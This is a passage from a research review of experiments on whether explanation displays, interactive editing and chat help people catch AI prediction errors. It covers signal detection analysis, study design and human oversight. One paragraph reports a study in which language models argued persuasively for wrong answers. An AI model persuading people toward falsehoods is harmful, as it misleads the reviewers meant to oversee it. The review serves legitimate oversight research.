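People's preferences are a poor basis for choosing how to lay out a model's reasoning, because they don't consistently match performance. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study were most satisfied with the graph, which also gave the best results, but Schröppel's participants gave higher ratings to a display that didn't help them. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), 16 people felt more in control when they could explore and edit a model's reasoning as a tree, but that doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

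The results are less clear than Lim and colleagues suggest, because the plan format beat plain text as the most helpful overall by only 13 votes to 11. When people were asked which format made wrong steps easiest to detect, plain text won by 16 votes to 6. A specific question like that may be more informative than asking people which display they like, but it can't replace counting the errors they find.

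## Letting the reviewer change the input or ask further questions

An interactive display lets the reviewer do something and see how the model responds. The reviewer might edit the input to see whether the prediction changes, choose which parts of the input the model uses, or ask follow-up questions. (The clickable reasoning steps in the last section are a simpler case, because clicking only reveals or highlights text that already exists.)

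Editing, steering and chatting take extra time, and so far they have not clearly helped people catch more errors than a static display. In controlled studies, people often liked the interactive version anyway. In one experiment, people who could chat with a language model were much more likely to give up a correct answer. Results have been better when reviewers could correct what the model has detected.

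### Editing the input

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an editor for single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A classifier sorts each beat into one of four types, one normal and three abnormal. The display shows the 50 most similar training beats and how many belong to each type. A doctor can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the beat, and the software then finds the training beats most similar to the edited version.

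Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students judged 12 beats with each of three displays. The prediction was wrong for four of the 12.

| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbors | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbors and editor | 67% | 50% |

The improvement over LIME came with the neighbors. Adding the editor made no measurable difference, since the gap between 48% and 50% is about one decision out of 56. This doesn't prove that the editor was useless, because the group was small and everyone used the editor last.

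Suresh and colleagues base the benefits they attribute to the editor on what participants said while thinking aloud. Ten participants used it to test ideas about the model. One suspected that the model had labeled a beat "ventricular" because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would make the neighbors mostly normal. It did, and the participant became more confident in the label. But another participant pointed out that the main spike of a ventricular beat should be broad. The edit had confirmed a guess about the model without showing that the diagnosis was correct.

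Some participants made small edits to see how stable the prediction was, and one became wary when the prediction changed too easily. Such instability is a reasonable warning sign, but software could run the same test automatically. Others couldn't interpret what they saw. Edits meant to make a beat look more abnormal sometimes made the neighbors more normal, probably because 89% of the beats in the dataset were normal. The students often couldn't think of anything to test.

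In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran a much larger test, with 1,296 crowd workers on each of three tasks. In two tasks, workers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release, and in the third they identified a person's profession from a short biography. The static explanation colored the important features. The interactive one also let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction.

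Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy or reduce overreliance on any task, though people found the assistance more useful on the two tasks about defendants. Sessions took about 12 minutes with interactive explanations and 7 without. (The second figure includes people who had no help at all, so it somewhat exaggerates the cost of interaction.)

The lack of benefit makes sense for these models, which add up a number for each feature. Changing a defendant's age from 30 to 40 shifts the score by the same amount whatever else is in the profile. The reviewer therefore learns nothing about a particular defendant from an edit except how close the prediction was to changing, which a confidence score would also show.

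Interaction may also have drawn attention to the wrong things. In one of the defendant datasets, people who used the interactive version were more likely to say that race and sex had influenced their decisions. In a pilot study, the 15 participants either ignored the controls or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

### Choosing where the model looks

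CHM-Corr, the bird classifier that matches patches between photos, sometimes relies on patches of background or on parts that many species share. In a 2024 study, Nguyen and colleagues let people choose the patches and run the classifier again. In one example, the classifier labeled a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body. When the user added the beak, the classifier gave the right answer.

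Participants tried about two new selections per photo on average. They judged 73.57% of the original predictions correctly and rejected 59.39% of the wrong ones, about the same as with the fixed display (72.68% and 60.13%).

What people decided depended on how the classifier responded:

| Original prediction | After the user chose patches | Share of original predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stayed the same | 9.20% |
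| Correct | Changed | 24.79% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.43% |

A change was a real warning sign. Working backward from the averages, roughly a quarter of correct predictions changed at some point, compared with at least half of the wrong ones. But when a wrong prediction stayed the same, people seem to have found that reassuring, and they rejected it less often than people with the fixed display rejected wrong predictions in general. The two effects may have canceled out. (The errors that survived may also have been harder to spot in the first place.)

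Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering might help more with cluttered photos. Most birds in this dataset are large and centered, so the automatically chosen patches are usually adequate.

### Asking follow-up questions

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 342 crowd workers multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and chemistry. Each person could question a language model on half of them. People using the best of the four models, an early version of GPT-3, answered 69% correctly and sent about 1.8 queries per question. In all five subjects, they did better than people working alone. But in US foreign policy, the model did better by itself than people did with its help.

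The study had no group that saw a single fixed answer from the model, so the gain could come from the answers themselves rather than from being able to ask further questions. It also doesn't report how often people overruled a wrong answer. *ChatBench* (2025) measures the share of conversations in which the AI's last answer was wrong but the person still answered correctly, which is closer to error detection.

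In a second task, 350 people solved crosswords with a chatbot. They rated the same GPT-3 model as the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved accuracy on only one, and people who used it on another did significantly worse. When asked which US vice president had resigned, it named Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. When asked for the *two* vice presidents who had resigned, it gave Spiro Agnew, which is right, and Nixon again. Crossword solvers can at least check answers independently, because a wrong answer often won't fit the letters that cross it.

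One player learned to confirm answers by asking the same question in several ways. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) suggests that this is a poor check. In tests on short factual questions, asking again or telling the model it was wrong rarely fixed an error. For 81 errors that had already persisted when the question was repeated once, asking again or starting a new chat fixed almost none, while supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95%. But a reviewer who can supply the correct answer doesn't need the model's help to find the error. The tests used small models, and larger ones may correct themselves more often.

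*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test of conversation as a form of explanation. 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Three other groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat. The first group's chat was scripted, the second's was scripted and referred to the features the person had relied on, and the third's was run by GPT-4.

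The last column of the table shows how often people kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | Average time | Final accuracy | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 min | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 52 min | 67% | 23% |
| Scripted chat using the person's own criteria | 45 min | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 min | 63% | 11% |

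Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and everyone would have done better by copying the AI. But people with any of the explanations gave up correct answers far more often than people without them, and the GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard. Its users also understood less about which features mattered to the AI than people with the other explanations did. (He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so it wasn't part of their preregistered comparison.)

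The paper's abstract says that conversation raised trust compared with the dashboard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with no explanation, the dashboard and the scripted chats raised one kind of trust, the feeling that the system was understandable and predictable. The GPT-4 chat did not significantly raise any trust rating, even though it had the worst effect on behavior.

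A smaller study, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger et al., 2026), also found no advantage for conversation. Its 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals using a deliberately flawed model. One group could ask a chatbot for help understanding the model's charts, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. When later asked where the model made its largest errors, the chatbot group chose correctly 34% of the time and the other group 31%. Guessing would give 17%. The results are preliminary, and many participants made little use of the chatbot or the list.

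Conversation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with a language model told to argue for a particular answer. These conversations were much more persuasive than a one-line hint. When people never learned the correct answers, a model that had always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always argued for right answers persuaded them 38% of the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%.

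A model told to argue for a falsehood differs from one that makes an unintended mistake. Still, the result suggests that people can't easily tell from the conversation alone whether to believe the model, and most reviewers get no such feedback.

### When interaction is worth the time

Interaction can help more when the reviewer adds evidence about the case that the model missed. A concept bottleneck model allows this. It is a classifier that first detects a few named features and then predicts from those alone. If $g(x)$ is the list of features it detects in the input $x$, its prediction is $f(g(x))$. A reviewer who sees a mistake in the list can correct the list to $\tilde{c}$, and the model then predicts $f(\tilde{c})$.

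Suppose a model tells two sparrows apart by adding 1 point for a warm-colored eyebrow and subtracting 2 for a striped chest. A positive total means Le Conte's sparrow and a negative one means Savannah sparrow. If the model detects the eyebrow but misses the stripes, the total is 1 and it predicts Le Conte's. A reviewer who sees the stripes can mark them as present without knowing either species. The total then falls to −1, and the prediction changes to Savannah.

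In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people. In the first study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 81% of the time when they saw only the model's prediction and 83% when they also saw features such as time pressure, whether or not they could change them. Seeing fixed features helped people catch the model's errors. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction.

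The second study used two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that correcting features can make people more accurate than they are alone or with only the prediction, if the task feels difficult, the features are easy to identify and people use the controls. The sparrow task fits the first two conditions better than the email task, where judging "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. The third condition weakens the evidence, because people who choose to use the controls may be more careful anyway.

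Follow-up questions could also bring in new evidence if the system answers by retrieving another passage from a trusted source instead of elaborating on its earlier output. None of these experiments tests that design on its own. The design also depends on people asking questions, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

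Before building a control, a designer can list the results a reviewer might get from using it and work out what the reviewer should do after each one. If the reviewer should do the same thing every time, the control can only waste the reviewer's time. If one result would justify rejecting the prediction, as when a visible stripe reverses the label, the designer should check whether software could run the test automatically. Controls are most worth a reviewer's time when they need something only the reviewer can see or knows.

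## Testing whether people really detect more errors

To find out whether a display helps people catch mistakes, a designer has to run an experiment that counts how many wrong predictions and how many correct predictions people reject. A display can look convincing in a demonstration and get high ratings without helping anyone catch more mistakes.

### Control groups

The basic test compares people who see the new display with people who see only the prediction. If the finished product will also show a confidence score, another group should see the prediction with only the score, because a low score is already a warning. Bansal and colleagues included such a group, and none of their explanations did significantly better than the score alone. In the studies of filtered highlights and of neighbors from five bird species, every group saw an explanation.

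To learn which part of a display helps, a designer can test the same display with that part hidden. Nguyen and colleagues did this by showing some people the neighbors without the boxes that marked matching bird parts. A stricter test replaces the part with a sham version. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a study of fake hotel reviews in which one group saw a random heatmap. This tests whether people respond to what a heatmap highlights or just to seeing one.

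*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) used a similar control in a test of 14 AI models that judged answers. Plausible explanations made the models more likely to accept answers, while explanation-like text with no specific content made them slightly more likely to reject answers. The content of the explanations therefore seems to have affected the models' judgments, though people may react differently.

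A design that takes a lot of staff time should also be compared with other uses of that time. Berger and colleagues used data from ten earlier studies to simulate one alternative, in which one person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide with the AI's advice. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. But when the AI was wrong, the tie-breaking method gave the right answer about 12 points less often, so it would be a poor choice for an organization that mainly wants to catch errors.

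### Cases and errors

Researchers should test every display on the same cases, because some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. The 2021 comparison of neighbors and heatmaps came close by using one classifier for every group, but the later study of matching parts did not. That study reports 7,200 test images, 600 for each combination of display and dataset, so even the versions with and without boxes may have used different photos.

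The cases should also be a random sample. Lai and colleagues first gave everyone the same 20 movie reviews to reduce random variation. That made the groups comparable, but the researchers found a gain from filtering only when they drew new reviews for each person.

A large shared pool meets both requirements. For example, a designer can draw 300 wrong and 300 correct predictions at random, use the same 600 for every display, and give each reviewer 30 of them.

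Tests of error detection should use mistakes the model actually made. Researchers often plant errors instead so that they know exactly where each one is, but a planted error may leave traces that a real one would not. If someone changes one number in a finished calculation, the next line may no longer follow from it. A model that gets the same number wrong would probably carry it forward, so the rest of the calculation would look consistent.

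Zhou and colleagues planted errors and found a large benefit from interactive reasoning steps, while Schröppel used a model's own mistakes and found no benefit from a different interactive design. The displays also differed in other ways, so planting may not explain the different results. Still, researchers who find a gain with planted errors should repeat the test with real ones. An expert can mark the first wrong step in each wrong answer, so researchers still know where the error is, which is the main advantage of planting.

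### Participants and time

Online studies usually exclude people who aren't paying attention. That is reasonable if the researchers use separate attention checks, but excluding people for low accuracy on the task itself distorts the result. In the study of matching parts, Nguyen and colleagues removed anyone who scored 55% or less. When half of the predictions are wrong, a person who accepts everything scores 50%, so this rule removes the people who overrely most. A display that produces many such people will look better than it is. (The paper gives 355 participants for birds both before and after this step, so it is unclear how many the rule removed.)

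The study of neighbors from five species, also by Nguyen and colleagues, did not filter out poor performers. Its single-species group averaged 54.55%, so the 55% rule would have removed roughly half of it. The lack of filtering may be one reason why this group detected only 22% of errors, compared with 33% for people shown plain neighbors in the earlier study. It is safer to set the exclusion rule in advance, base it on attention checks, and report how many people it removes from each group.

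Researchers should also record how long each decision takes, since a display that only slows people down may be no better than asking them to take their time. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who explored evidence without an AI recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, and people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. The two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

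Unequal practice can distort these times. In Lai and colleagues' first study, people with filtered highlights seemed to work somewhat faster, but they had already practiced on ten sample reviews. In the second study, where nobody had that practice, filtering made no difference to speed.

### Separating better judgment from readiness to reject

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones, or by rejecting more predictions of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. In this theory, each prediction looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects any prediction above a certain level of suspicion. Wrong predictions look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too.

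In the usual version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes, the suspicion levels of wrong and correct predictions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. With $D$ for the error-detection rate and $F$ for the false-rejection rate, it is

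$$d' = z(D) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its center, so $z(50\%)$ is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the center, so $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Similarly, $z(16\%)$ is about −1.

Suppose Ana rejects 84% of wrong predictions and 50% of correct ones. Her d′ is 1 − 0 = 1. Ben rejects 50% of wrong predictions and 16% of correct ones, so his d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1. They are equally good at telling wrong predictions from correct ones, but Ana is readier to reject. The criterion, $c$, measures this difference:

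$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(D) + z(F)\bigr]$$

A reviewer with a higher $c$ is more reluctant to reject predictions. Ana's $c$ is −0.5 and Ben's is 0.5. When $c$ is 0, a reviewer is as likely to accept a wrong prediction as to reject a correct one.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. If people reject 45 out of 45 wrong predictions, the corrected rate is 45.5 ÷ 46 = 98.9%, which gives a $z$ of about 2.3.

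### What the published rates show

The last two columns of this table are a new calculation from the group rates in three papers.

| Display | Errors detected | False rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Reluctance to reject (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: no explanation | 41.2% | 10.1% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Birds: plain neighbors | 33.2% | 3.7% | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Birds: CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 38.8% | 7.3% | 1.17 | 0.87 |
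| Birds: CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Birds: five neighbors from the predicted species | 22.3% | 9.0% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Birds: one neighbor from each of five species | 49.3% | 20.2% | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reviews: original highlights | 55.6% | 6.4% | 1.66 | 0.69 |
| Reviews: filtered highlights | 68.5% | 4.9% | 2.14 | 0.59 |

(The first four rows come from the study of matching parts, where the group without an explanation still saw a confidence score. Its 10.1% is the paper's own figure and differs slightly from the 10.22% that follows from the overall averages.)

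The boxes on matching parts mainly made people more willing to reject predictions. EMD-Corr, the other classifier with boxes, shows the same pattern (d′ was 1.09 with the boxes hidden and 1.04 with them visible). Telling people to be more suspicious might have had a similar effect, though nobody tested that.

People shown plain neighbors had the highest sensitivity (d′) in that study, even though they caught the fewest errors. They may have been fairly good at telling correct predictions from wrong ones but too willing to accept predictions overall. This is uncertain because they judged a different classifier's mistakes, and because small changes in a false-rejection rate as low as 3.7% have a large effect on d′.

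People who saw neighbors from five species wrongly rejected 20.2% of correct predictions. At that rate, they would have caught about 40% of errors if their sensitivity had been 0.58, the same as the other group's. So greater readiness to reject predictions can account for about 18 points of the 27-point gain in error detection, leaving 9 for better judgment.

A greater readiness to reject predictions can't explain why people detected more errors with filtered highlights. They detected 68.5% of errors, with a false-rejection rate of 4.9%. At the original sensitivity and the same false-rejection rate, people would have detected only about 50% of errors.

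These values come from group averages, which can hide differences between people. Suppose one person rejects 97.7% of wrong predictions and 50% of correct ones, and another rejects 50% of wrong predictions and 2.3% of correct ones. Each has a d′ of 2, but their average rates give a d′ of 1.28. A display that makes people similarly willing to reject predictions could therefore raise the group d′ without improving anyone's judgment. Researchers with the individual data can avoid this problem by calculating d′ for each person or using a statistical model that allows for these differences. Comparisons across the three studies are also unreliable, because the tasks, cases and exclusion rules differed.

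Other research suggests that shifts in readiness are common. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, an AI recommendation made people readier to say that a theme was present, whether or not it came with an explanation. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. (Their d′ measures how well people solved the puzzles, not how well they caught the AI's errors, so it isn't comparable with the values above.)

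Berger and colleagues applied signal detection theory to people's use of AI advice. Across 16 versions of explained advice, they found no clear overall change in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice or in their readiness to accept it.

### When errors are rarer than in the test

Most of these experiments make about half of the predictions wrong, because a realistic share of errors would require far more cases. The classifier in the study of five species is right 88.59% of the time, so a person would see only three or four errors in 30 random photos and would need about 130 photos to see 15. Making half of the predictions wrong is a sensible way to measure error detection and false rejections, but the resulting total accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in normal use.

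For 1,000 bird photos at this classifier's normal error rate, the study's group rates give:

| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 114 | 25 | 56 |
| Correct labels rejected, out of 886 | 80 | 179 |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy at the normal error rate | 83.2% | 76.3% |

The display that won by 10 points in the experiment would lose by 7 in normal use. Accepting every label without looking would beat both, at 88.6%. (Even the 10-point win is slightly too large, because 53% of the predictions in the first group's trials were wrong, compared with 50% in the second. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions in both groups, the gain is about 8 points.)

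Total accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they are not. A display that raises both error detection and false rejections is worth using when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed error}}{\text{cost of a false rejection}} > \frac{(1-w)\,\Delta F}{w\,\Delta D}$$

where $w$ is the share of predictions that are wrong, and $\Delta D$ and $\Delta F$ are the increases in the two rates. Here the right-hand side is (0.8859 × 11.21) ÷ (0.1141 × 27.03), or about 3.2. Showing five species therefore pays off only if missing an error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct label. That is unlikely for a casual birdwatcher, but a similar design for identifying edible mushrooms could easily meet it. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the classifier would have to be wrong more than 29% of the time. Filtered highlights avoid this trade-off, because they improved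 both rates.

The normal error rate also changes how suspicious people should be. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best threshold depends on how common the errors are, how sensitive the person is and how much each kind of mistake costs. If both mistakes are equally costly, the best criterion under the bell-curve model is

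$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)$$

When half of the predictions are wrong, the best value of $c$ is 0. Every group in the table of sensitivities had a higher $c$, so they all accepted too many predictions for their experiment. At the normal error rate, however, the best value for people who see five species is about 2.5. Their $c$ was 0.43, so they would reject far too many predictions at that rate.

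In practice, people might become less suspicious after learning that the classifier is usually right. They would then reject fewer correct predictions but also catch fewer errors. A designer can measure both rates in a test where half the predictions are wrong, then run a smaller test at the normal error rate to see how much people's behavior changes.

### How large a study has to be

In the study of five species, individual error-detection rates had a standard deviation of 15 to 17 points, partly because each person saw only about 15 wrong predictions. A common rule of thumb for the number of people per group is

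$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between people and $\Delta$ is the smallest gain worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of finding a real gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With $s$ at 17 points, a 10-point gain requires about 46 people per group, and a 5-point gain requires about 185. Palod and colleagues had about 25 people per display when they tested reasoning traces, so they could easily have missed a useful improvement.

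Changes in sensitivity are harder to measure because d′ combines the uncertainty of two rates. The increase from 0.58 to 0.82 with five species has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so it could be due to chance. The increase of 0.47 with filtered highlights has a margin of about 0.35, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The boxes on matching parts produced no measurable change, but with a margin of about 0.2, they could still have had a small effect. These margins are rough, and those for the filtered highlights and the boxes are probably somewhat too narrow because they treat one person's decisions as independent.

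### From experiments to human oversight

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same ideas to human oversight of AI in general. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and that researchers can use signal detection theory to identify what affects how well people distinguish errors from correct outputs and how readily they report errors. They also apply the theory to detecting unfair outputs, for which researchers must first choose a standard of fairness so they can count the errors people miss.

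*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task. It distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available to the overseer in time from whether the overseer notices them. An explanation could help with either, but an overseer can't detect an error if the evidence is never shown.

These questions matter legally because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check this. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as whether overseers have been trained and have a stop button. Or researchers could run an experiment to see whether overseers detect and correct faulty outputs.

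Experiments provide direct evidence, but they are expensive, their results may not apply to other settings, and organizations may have to repeat them when the system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining experiments with checklists, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would still miss some problems. If the checklist covers only whether reviewers receive an explanation, every display of neighbors or highlights in the table would pass, including the one with which people accepted 78% of wrong predictions.

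## What the successful designs share

Fok and Weld think that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the prediction. This fits the mazes and the quoted passages well but some of the other designs less well, and it is hard to test unless someone decides in advance which explanations count as verifiable. More of the evidence fits a narrower claim, that successful designs show the reviewer something that tends to look different when the prediction is wrong, and that the reviewer knows enough to notice.

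### What the reviewer compares

| Design | What the reviewer compares | Knowledge needed | Does a wrong prediction look different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Highlighted parts with the reviewer's own idea of what matters | Which features matter, and which label they favor | Often not, because sensible features can lead to a wrong label |
| Neighbors from the predicted class | The input with the best matches for one label | Which visible differences matter | Often not, if other classes look similar |
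| Neighbors from several likely classes | The input with examples of rival labels | Which visible differences matter | Yes, if the right class is included and matches visibly better |
| Neighbors with the model's past predictions | The neighbors' true labels with the model's labels for them | None | Sometimes, because the model may have misclassified the neighbors too |
| Patch correspondence | A marked part of the input with a marked part of an exemplar | Which visible differences matter | Only if the marked parts differ between the classes |
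| Selective explanation | The remaining highlights with the predicted label | What the highlighted words mean | Somewhat more than with the original highlights |
| Quoted evidence | The question and answer with a passage | How to read the passage, and whether to trust the source | Yes, if the passage fails to connect the answer to the question |
| Reasoning steps | Each step with the problem and earlier steps | Enough to judge each step | Yes for a false step, but much less for a missing one |

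Most of the designs below the first row show material that doesn't come from the model alone, such as labeled photos, a source text or the numbers in a problem. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) suggests why this might matter. It argues that an explanation derived only from the model can teach people how the model behaves, but can't by itself show them when the model is wrong, because the prediction is already the model's best guess. To detect errors, people also need some knowledge of the task.

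Their example is an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort news articles by topic. The alien can learn from a highlight on the word "basketball" that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, but not whether the article really is about sports.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already knows how inputs relate to right answers. Such an explanation can help people only because they overlook things in the input or lack knowledge, such as what a hooded warbler looks like. A highlight can help with the first problem, and a labeled photo can help with both.

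But material from outside the model isn't enough. Neighbors from the predicted class can mislead people even though they are real photos with correct labels. The last column of the table matters more. It is vague as it stands, but a likelihood ratio makes it precise.

### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 20 are wrong. Some feature of the display, such as a passage that doesn't mention the question's subject, appears with 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. That is 12 wrong predictions and 8 correct ones, so a reviewer who sees the feature should put the chance of an error at 60%.

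Now suppose the sign still appears with 60% of the wrong predictions, but also with 50% of the correct ones. That is 12 wrong predictions and 40 correct ones, so the sign is nearly useless because seeing it raises the chance of an error only from 20% to 23%.

The likelihood ratio captures the difference:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{prediction wrong})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{prediction correct})}$$

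Multiplying the odds of an error by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A ratio of 6 raises them to 1.5 (a 60% chance), and a ratio of 1.2 raises them to 0.3 (23%). A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, so the sign doesn't help people judge whether the prediction is wrong.

Few papers report these ratios, but some include enough data to calculate them. The first three rows below come from counts in the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, and the last two from Lai and colleagues' study of filtered highlights. In a task with two labels, a word that supports the true label is evidence against a wrong prediction.

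| Sign | With wrong predictions | With correct predictions | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misclassified both neighbors | 29% (23 of 78) | 0% (0 of 130) | At least about 13 | At least about 76% |
| The model misclassified one of the two neighbors | 28% (22 of 78) | 28% (37 of 130) | 1.0 | 20% |
| LIME scores for and against nearly cancel out | 53% (41 of 78) | 18% (23 of 130) | 3.0 | 43% |
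| A random highlighted word opposes the prediction, original highlights | 35.9% | 22.3% | 1.6 | 29% |
| A random highlighted word opposes the prediction, filtered highlights | 43.5% | 20.8% | 2.1 | 34% |

(The ratio in the first row would be infinite if taken literally. The lower limit allows for the possibility that the sign appears with up to 2.3% of correct predictions, which 130 cases can't rule out. The first three rows count decisions, and several people may have judged the same case, so all of these figures are rough.)

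Surprisingly, one misclassified neighbor (second row) was equally common with right and wrong predictions. People seem to have treated it as a warning anyway. When the AI was right, they overrode it in 10 of the 37 cases with one misclassified neighbor (27%), compared with 6 of the 93 cases with none (6%). When the AI was wrong, they were no better at finding the right answer with one misclassified neighbor (5 of 22) than with none (9 of 33).

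The third row has the opposite problem, because nearly balanced LIME scores were a useful sign that people hardly ever mentioned. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer in 22% of the cases with the sign and 19% of the cases without it. A high ratio therefore shows only that the information is on the screen. A designer who finds such a sign may have to point it out to users.

Even a very reliable sign can miss most errors. The sign in the first row covers only 29% of the wrong predictions.

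Some suspicious-looking signs have a ratio below 1. The newsgroup classifier was usually right when it relied on the word "Posting". Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest telling people how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular feature. If a model is 80% accurate overall but 90% accurate when it relies on "Chicago" to detect fake hotel reviews, an odd-looking highlight on that word is a reason to accept the prediction.

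### Other explanations for the gains

People might catch more errors for reasons that have little to do with verification. The display might let them compare rival answers, make them generally suspicious, conflict with their own idea of what matters, or help them learn about the classes. Several studies distinguish between some of these causes, but none distinguishes between all of them.

Being able to compare answers probably explains part of the gain from probable-class neighbors. But in that test by Nguyen and colleagues, people also learned about four more species from the five-species display, and much of the gain came because they were more willing to reject predictions. Not all the successful designs let people compare answers, either, since a quoted sentence or a path through a maze usually supports only one.

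The boxes on matching bird parts made people reject more predictions, both correct and wrong, so general suspicion could explain their effect. Suspicion can't explain the gains from a spoken sentence of evidence or from filtered highlights on random reviews, because in both cases people rejected fewer correct predictions.

In the study of matching parts, Nguyen and colleagues showed people the same kind of examples with and without boxes, so the extra rejections probably came from the boxes and not from learning what the species looks like.

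In the think-aloud study, people did more than copy the neighbors' labels. Copying the nearest neighbor's true label would have been right 63% of the time on the income task and 60% on the biography task, while people who were shown neighbors were right about 71% of the time on both.

### When an explanation clashes with what people expect

Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two ways people can use their own knowledge to tell from an explanation that a prediction may be wrong. People may notice that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the name of a city when judging whether a review is fake. Or they may notice that it used a relevant feature the wrong way round, for example by treating more education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

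In one study, 242 people judged from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. The predictions and explanations came from an invented model. Some participants saw the two features labeled "feature A" and "feature B", which kept them from using most of what they knew about the task. These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

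The more direct test of explanations used 70 people who said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The researchers kept the predictions the same and changed only which feature the explanation highlighted:

| Model's prediction | Agreement when it highlighted education | Agreement when it highlighted age |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | 90.7% | 83.6% |
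| Contradicts the person's education | 22.1% | 25.0% |

In the first row, a less sensible explanation reduced agreement by a statistically significant 7 points. A surprising prediction reduced it by about 60 points or more, whichever feature the model highlighted. People seem to have judged mostly by whether the answer looked right to them.

Reasons that clash with people's expectations can make them reject a prediction, but the effect in this experiment was small. The experiment measured agreement rather than error detection, because the invented predictions had no right answers. Clashing reasons help people detect errors only if they appear more often when the model is wrong than when it is right, which is what the likelihood ratio measures.

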